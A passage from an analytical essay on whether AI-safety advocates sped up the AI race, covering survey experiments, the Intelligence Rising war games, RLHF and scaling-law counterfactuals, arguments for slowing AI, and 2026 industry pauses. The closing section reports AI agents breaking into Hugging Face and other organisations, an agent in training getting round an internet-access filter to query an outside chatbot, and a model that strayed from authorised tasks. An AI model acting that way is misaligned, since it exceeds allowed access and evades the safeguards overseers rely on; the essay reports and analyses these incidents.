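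The last result makes the others hard to interpret. If people didn't believe the forecast, the experiment can't show how they would act if they believed it. An investor convinced by months of studying AI that AGI is two years away is in a very different position from someone who has just read a paragraph about it.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested better-informed readers. He invited 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 took part, about two-thirds of them academics. Each read one of four texts: an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI. They rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading. Concern about catastrophe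 rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect and no significant difference between the texts.

Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing only their answers afterwards would reliably detect differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, but not smaller ones. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but could still miss a moderate effect. None of the nine statements addressed whether companies should build AI faster or governments should restrain it. One participant complained that the United States was restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtook it, but may well have thought so before reading anything.

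Researchers have also run an experiment on officials, who probably didn't know they were taking part. With the help of a think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or one about a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information or just described the think tank. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories increased engagement, measured by clicks on links or webinar sign-ups, by about 30% compared with the plain description, and worked at least as well as expert information. Stories about AI get legislators' attention, but a legislator who clicks on one about China may want to beat China, regulate AI or just learn more.

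No published experiment seems to have varied whether people are told AI can be stopped while keeping its predicted date and danger the same. Newer studies mostly examine other questions. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which ran in June 2026, showed people different videos about AI and measured support for regulating it, but most of its other questions are about jobs, income and taxes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies the proposed rules, for example whether they favour safety or innovation, but not the forecast for AI.

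### The Intelligence Rising games

Unlike surveys, strategy games let researchers watch people make a series of decisions. In Intelligence Rising, players compete to build "radically transformative AI", a category that includes AGI. Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides how to use its research capacity, and it can keep some moves secret. If a team deploys the final technology, a dice roll partly determines whether it is safe.

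*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When the teams made all their research public, the companies almost always began to race. They competed for researchers and computing power, and they told governments how important safety was but often neglected it. In most games the governments then joined in by funding or otherwise backing their own country's companies, and in a large minority they competed directly.

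Often more than one team finished the race on the last turn, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. In quite a few games the trailing side attacked the leader, usually with cyberattacks but sometimes with troops and in a few games with nuclear weapons. Other games ended in hurried negotiations. A few produced an agreement to slow down or build the technology jointly, but usually at least one important team secretly broke it.

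No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the person running the game explicitly offered that choice almost every time. Some teams paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended without catastrophe. This suggests that restraint is easier before AGI is within reach, which would be a reason to negotiate early.

The games are weak evidence that races are natural. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game to resemble a race. Its rules include a "technology tree" that leads to transformative AI, so players know from the start that the technology is possible and roughly how to reach it. The rules also make companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and progress is deliberately fast. Players who race may only be doing what the rules reward. The final turn adds to the pressure, because teams gain nothing by waiting and face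 no real consequences if they cause human extinction.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed and ran the games, decided which moves succeeded and later wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They relied partly on memory, since they had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players already knew something about AI risk, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences. The games were about an AI race, which the players already expected and the organizers worried about.

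These biases matter less for the finding that nobody delayed deployment, because players who had heard all the arguments for caution should have been the most likely to wait. Their choices resemble those in the 2026 experiment in which participants who had fallen behind were more willing to develop AI unsafely. But in both cases, the organisers had already decided that there would be a race.

The games may be more useful as an example of the message critics complain about. Groups from AI companies played four games, and groups from think tanks or other non-profits played seven. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that playing could greatly change people's beliefs and made the idea of transformative AI seem normal. A policy adviser could therefore finish a game believing that a race with China was likely. But the adviser would also have seen how badly races tend to end, and the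 researchers conclude that there is "no predetermined path" for AI technology.

### An experiment closer to the charge

Almost all these studies used members of the public, students or workshop guests, whereas the accusation is about influence on founders, investors and officials. Average effects may also be the wrong thing to measure. A talk about AGI could change the industry by persuading just one of 10,000 listeners to start a company like DeepMind, but a survey of all 10,000 would detect no average effect.

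A better experiment would recruit people whose decisions affect AI development, such as venture investors and legislators' staff. All of them would read that many experts expect AGI within ten years and that it could cause a catastrophe. One group would read nothing else. A second would also read that nobody can stop its development, even by acting together, and a third that companies and governments could stop it if they agreed to. The researchers could take the second group's argument from Amodei's January 2026 essay and the third group's from Grace's 2022 essay.

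Participants would next estimate the chance of AGI within ten years if one leading company stopped, and if all of them did. This would show whether the text had changed their beliefs, which was the problem with Menon and Zhang's forecasts. Then they would make a choice with real consequences. Investors could choose to meet either a startup that trains AI models or one that doesn't. Legislators' staff could book a briefing on negotiating a pause or one on staying ahead of China. A year later, the researchers would check what the participants had funded or proposed.

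If critics are right, investors who read that AI is unstoppable should choose the AI startup more often than investors who read that it can be stopped, and legislative staff should choose the briefing on a pause less often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40% in either choice, the researchers would need nearly 400 investors and 400 staff for each text, or about 1,200 of each in total. That many investors would be hard to recruit, but the email experiment reached several times that many legislative offices.

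Researchers could test the same idea by changing the rules in a randomly chosen half of Intelligence Rising games. Under the new rules, the technology tree might turn out to be a dead end, and teams would score points for a safe world no matter who reached powerful AI first. If players raced just as often under the new rules, the original rules could not be the main reason for the races.

Many participants would already have heard for years that nobody can stop AI, so reading it again might change little. Comparing people who read that AI can be stopped with people who read nothing about it may be more informative. If the first group were more willing than the second to support a pause, that would suggest the belief in inevitability had been reducing their support.

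## Whether the race would have come anyway

The last step in the causal argument rests on estimates, because nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone if people had acted differently. Two alternatives are worth considering: one in which the people who feared AI never founded or worked for AI companies, and one in which they campaigned from the start to slow AI down.

The effect of removing the worried founders and researchers depends on how many are removed. If only Amodei and a few colleagues were missing, OpenAI would still exist and Sutskever would still want more processors. If everyone who feared AI were missing, OpenAI would probably never have started, because Altman and Musk founded it largely out of fear of Google. Most published estimates of the time gained are for removing a few people or a single product.

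### Learning from human feedback

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human judgements, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the researchers then train the first program to get high scores from it. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. OpenAI later applied the method to language models by having people rank the models' answers.

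Paul Christiano, who developed the method with Amodei and others, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he worked on human feedback as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. He recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI. That suggests they weren't about to do it themselves, although academics had been training simple programs on human ratings and comparisons for years.

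The method proved valuable. When OpenAI tested it on language models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some of the improvement came from an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate answers written by people. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, in much the same way.

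DeepMind was close behind. In September 2022 it announced Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback but did not release. Geoffrey Irving, one of the senior researchers on Sparrow, had earlier led OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models. So if OpenAI's safety researchers had not done this work, the people most likely to have replaced them were also safety researchers, much as Ngo suspected. The method might have reached the public some months later without OpenAI's team, but the delay could have been much longer if DeepMind's team had been absent too.

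### How much time ChatGPT gained

Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He thought human feedback mattered less to profits than critics believed, because companies could do nearly as well by training models to imitate good answers. He also pointed out that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed up progress.

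Oliver Habryka disagreed in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He added that, apart from Anthropic, no other lab focused on capabilities had implemented its own version of the method in the year and a half after GPT-3. The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

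Christiano answered that ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was so easy to talk to and the public hadn't noticed how far AI had come since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this defence works only if OpenAI still exists in the imagined world.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared figures. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion would be 2% to 5%. Another commenter thought that total was far too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies, of which $10 billion would be 20%. Christiano thought that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks on average. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would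 go more directly into AGI than most AI spending. All three were guessing, and none set out a model that others could test.

Habryka worried more about the number of competitors than about how soon powerful AI would arrive. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than existing AGI laboratories, and thought regulation would be much harder once both had committed to AI. Christiano also suspected that new entrants mattered more than AI arriving a few weeks sooner. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this concern, because adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous even if it ends on the same day.

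They never settled whether ChatGPT needed human feedback. Habryka pointed to the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened users. Relying on another writer's guess, he thought Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and he concluded that alternatives to human feedback didn't produce something a company could sell. In another exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter cited Character.AI as evidence for the other side. People liked its chatbots, which the commenter thought, without being sure, relied on imitation and clever prompts.

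Christiano also argued that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used human feedback or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if somebody had persuaded him that the method would speed up commercial AI. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to concentrate on alignment, so Habryka was probably right that Schulman cared about safety, but the move doesn't show that Schulman would have held back.

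One commenter argued to Christiano that his work on human feedback did no good if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He is right that developing a technique sooner can do both good and harm. But anyone who defends his work this way has to use the same estimate of how much sooner it came when counting the good and the harm. If safety researchers got human feedback two years early, so did companies selling chatbots.

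### The scaling laws and GPT-3

Christiano thought the critics should have focused instead on a stronger case for harm, that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models in the first place.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and others at OpenAI published *scaling laws* for these models. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. The researchers found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, data or parameters. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11% if the model and its data grew in step. Some of the curves held over a more than ten-millionfold range. Before paying to train a much larger model, a company could therefore estimate how well it would predict text. As henryaj argues, this made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions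 of dollars on a single model.

Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) traces the idea that models improve predictably with size to the Chinese search company Baidu, where Amodei worked on speech recognition from November 2014 and saw "very smooth trends" as his team enlarged its models. His colleague Greg Diamos called the finding the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. Diamos and other Baidu researchers published similar curves for translation, language, images and speech in December 2017, so a commercial laboratory had documented the basic pattern two years before OpenAI did. But Baidu's AI team fell apart, and nobody there used the curves to justify building a giant language model.

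OpenAI did so with GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020. The model had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. The journalist Karen Hao describes the decision in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, in a passage henryaj quotes. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia processors, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Many colleagues doubted this would work, and some argued that scaling up gradually would be more measured and scientific. Amodei insisted, and other OpenAI leaders backed him. According to Big Technology, he got 50% to 60% of the company's computing power, and the project cost tens of millions of dollars.

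If Hao is right, Amodei got GPT-3 built sooner than his colleagues would have. But he wasn't solely responsible, because he needed the other leaders' support, and even the colleagues who favoured gradual scaling wanted larger models.

Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with Amodei to co-found Anthropic, remembers "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". He told Big Technology that they had done the scaling laws and could see how the models would become good. This is some of the clearest evidence that Anthropic's founders believed powerful AI was coming, but it weakens the argument that others would have taken their place. If people outside the group couldn't yet see how the models would improve, they were less likely to pursue the same approach soon.

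Few outsiders seem to have been convinced about scaling even after GPT-3. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who believed in scaling early, doubted that GPT-3 would change many organisations' approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". The largest companies did not compete openly over chatbots until after ChatGPT.

Other companies were also building larger language models, though. Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020. If the largest models outside OpenAI had kept doubling in size every six months, one would have matched GPT-3 in about October 2021, nearly a year and a half after GPT-3 appeared. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and both companies had already seen GPT-2, so the delay without OpenAI might have been longer. Even so, the trend makes it hard to believe that GPT-3 was a decade ahead of other companies'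 models.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google had most of what it needed to build ChatGPT before OpenAI did. Its researchers introduced the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Safety research contributed nothing to the transformer, as Christiano noted, or to the method of first training a transformer to predict ordinary text, which Alec Radford developed at OpenAI. Big Technology says Google "mostly sat on" its discovery. This is a little harsh, since Google used transformers in its search engine from 2019, but it was much slower to offer the public a chatbot.

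In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and in May 2021 it announced a much larger successor, LaMDA. It released neither to the general public, citing concerns about safety and accuracy. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have threatened Google's income from search advertising. Ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA.

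Google evidently had the technology by 2022 but lacked a reason to take the risk of releasing it until OpenAI gave it one. Critics can therefore argue that without OpenAI, chatbots would have stayed in Google's laboratories for longer, and fewer investors would have seen what they could do.

But two of Google's chatbot researchers had already lost patience. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. They weren't known as safety advocates, and they wanted people to use what they had built. Their company is good evidence that some chatbot would soon have reached a large audience anyway, though GPT-3 was already out when they left and may have made the company easier to finance.

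### How a two-year gain can shrink to six months

If people who feared AI brought the first very large language model forward by two years, AGI would not necessarily arrive two years sooner. How much sooner it arrived would depend on what limits progress later.

In the example, the first very large model appears in 2020 with the safety-motivated researchers and in 2022 without them. AGI requires an output of 64 million advanced chips a year. In either case, AI companies are buying every chip they can get by 2026, and output then only doubles each year because factories take a long time to build. The earlier boom persuades chipmakers to expand a little sooner, so their output is six months ahead of what it would be without the researchers.

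| | With the early start | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First very large language model | 2020 | 2022 |
| Chip output at the start of 2026 | 4 million a year | 2.8 million a year |
| Output reaches 64 million a year | Start of 2030 | Middle of 2030 |

The two-year gain has shrunk to six months because companies that started late catch up on technique while everybody waits for chips. The remaining gain depends on how far the boom brought chipmakers' plans forward. It would range from nothing, if the boom had not affected those plans, to the full two years, if it had brought them forward by two years.

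The result would also be different if something other than chips held AI back. If AGI needed a series of difficult ideas, each building on the one before, a two-year head start might last to the end. If electricity or safety rules limited progress, the head start could disappear. The head start could even grow if early AI systems helped researchers build better ones.

Chips were plentiful when OpenAI trained GPT-3. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post written soon afterwards, estimated that the processors for it were worth about $5 million, or 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, though several companies scaling up a hundredfold could use up the supply. The main constraint in 2020 was finding people willing to bet on a very large model, and Amodei's group was willing. The limits have since shifted towards chip production and electricity supply. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue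 through 2030?* projects both and finds that by 2030 companies could probably train a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Safety researchers can't do much to speed up a chip factory or a power station, so their early contributions probably matter less to the date of AGI than to the date of GPT-3.

Christiano defends his work on related grounds, arguing that companies that underestimate language models for longer will spend less at first, then hurry to catch up once they discover their mistake. He would rather see the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a cheap run leaves more room for sudden growth. He thinks this catch-up spending cancels most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding human feedback.

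In his invented example, people have ten years between the first very large model and AGI with the early start, and eight and a half without it. The early start brings AGI six months sooner but gives people an extra year and a half to study large models. That is a good trade if safety researchers learn much more from large models than from small ones and governments use the warning, but a bad one if the extra time mostly attracts new competitors.

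### Katja Grace's case for slowing AI

The other imagined change is that safety advocates campaigned to slow AI from the beginning. In August 2022 Scott Alexander compared AI to a world in which oil companies and environmentalists all belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He then gave reasons to be wary of a fight, which Grace summarised and answered that December. He worried that a campaign would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so more reckless people would build AGI first. An agreement among all countries seemed wildly difficult to him, and he thought safety advocates would alienate researchers who might otherwise listen to them.

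Grace quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought campaigning for it would also make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies and Luddites. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In 2023 he called for an international shutdown, which would have bound Facebook too.

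Grace begins her reply by listing ways to slow AI, such as turning down a job or an investment, moving money to less dangerous research, publishing less, and agreeing in advance when a laboratory should stop. None of these needs a world government. Her examples of valuable technology that people have held back include a vaccine against strep A. She writes that American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. The example shows how strong caution can be, but someone who expects AI to cure diseases could cite it as a reason to fear regulation.

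Grace then questions whether AI is really an arms race. In one of her games, two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds loses 1 point. If only one player builds and nothing goes wrong, the builder takes 10 points from the other. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 10 points. Grace works through the case where that chance is 50%, and each player does best by copying the other. With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. She admits she made up the payoffs. She argues that someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill everybody has no reason to race, whatever a rival does.

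Another of her models allows safety research to leak to the other side. In one version, the rival races as hard as it can, and half of each player's safety work also protects the other player's AI. The best response is still to spend everything on safety. A player who does this gives up any chance of winning but makes the likely winner's AI much less dangerous. The result depends on the rival using the research, which a reckless rival might not do.

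Grace also thinks a short delay is worthwhile, because public opinion and relations between countries can change a lot in two years, and safety research continues in the meantime. She guesses, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown.

One participant in *We can prevent progress*, a LessWrong discussion, makes the good point in reply that slowing AI helps only if safety research doesn't slow down as well. He is fully confident that the US government could slow AI companies with red tape, but suspects that it would slow safety work even more. Grace had argued that clumsy rules would still slow AI, since obstructing something is easier than running it well. Both may be right, in which case the rules would delay AI, but safety researchers would get less done in the extra time.

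### Whether an early campaign could have worked

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that applies to any such campaign. A new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time they are obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

A public campaign in 2015 would have struggled, because few voters had heard of AGI and many AI researchers thought the danger imaginary. A law against training large language models would have seemed absurd when nobody had yet trained a useful one. Private persuasion might have done more. Before 2020, only a few dozen people had the skill, money and belief needed to scale up language models, and some of the most important were already worried about AI. Henryaj suggests they should have copied Szilard's first plan, secrecy. That plan failed for Szilard when Joliot-Curie's group published,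 and Baidu had already published its scaling curves by the end of 2017. But keeping GPT-3 small or unpublished would have required only one company to cooperate.

By 2023 people could see what AI did, but Microsoft and Google had already committed themselves to it. That March the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months by all the key developers, and for a government moratorium if they would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no frontier developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

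The safety community kept its friends in the AI companies after the letter, though Byrnes had feared it might lose them. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The backlash came mostly from investors such as Andreessen and, later, from officials in the Trump administration. Some of these people would have opposed AI regulation anyway. Still, a campaign in 2015 would have had fewer allies to help it survive such a backlash.

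MIRI also changed course in January 2024, when its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He thought that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and that MIRI should work for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. He saw some hope in how public debate had changed after events such as the release of ChatGPT. So ChatGPT, which critics blame for the race, also helped the campaign against the race find an audience. A year earlier, a commenter on Christiano's post had predicted that sudden advances would make ordinary people more willing to support regulation.

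In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and calls for a worldwide ban that covers even fairly small collections of advanced chips. The title rejects the replacement argument, because a more careful developer wouldn't help if anyone's AI would be fatal. The next month the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. In July 2026 employees at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose title resembles that of Amodei's September essay.

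None of these appeals produced a binding limit on AI development. But they came after at least a decade in which most of the community had tried other things, so their failure is weak evidence of what an earlier campaign could have achieved.

### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. By its own account, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after that run restarted. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models breached three organisations during tests.

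OpenAI went further later in September. On the 20th an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the decision instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

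These pauses refute the strongest claims that nobody can stop. A leading company halted valuable work in the middle of a race, though no treaty or law required it to. Critics can fairly ask why the industry treated this as impossible for so long. In January, Amodei was still calling even a substantial slowdown untenable.

Defenders of the safety community's decision to join the industry can point to the people working at the labs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company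 without such people might have patched its filters and carried on, so on this view the decision to join helped when it mattered.

Both arguments have gaps. Worried staff worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for years without stopping anything on this scale, and that changed only after a break-in at another company. A serious accident can also make a company stop because of lawsuits and angry customers rather than fear of extinction. Google, which had no founders from the safety community, kept LaMDA from the public partly to protect its reputation. But Google's caution lasted only until a rival released a better-known product, whereas OpenAI paused while its rivals were still competing.

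The August pauses were also too short to test the main objection to slowing down, that a rival will take the lead, because a company can lose two weeks and recover. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, rejected anything longer in September, telling an audience "We can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't. If they pulled ahead, he said, nothing else would matter. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a LessWrong post written after the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a compromise in which development continues more slowly until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most powerful existing systems. That would last much longer than the August pauses and would need rivals to slow down too.

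The companies' lobbying gives another reason for doubt. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, wrote in an X post quoted by Axios that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposed mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents to the public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the lack of such a policy "the big issue" and said it was not unique to OpenAI. OpenAI can stop its own training without a law, but it can't make its competitors stop. Mandatory audits are among the few measures under discussion that would also apply to them.
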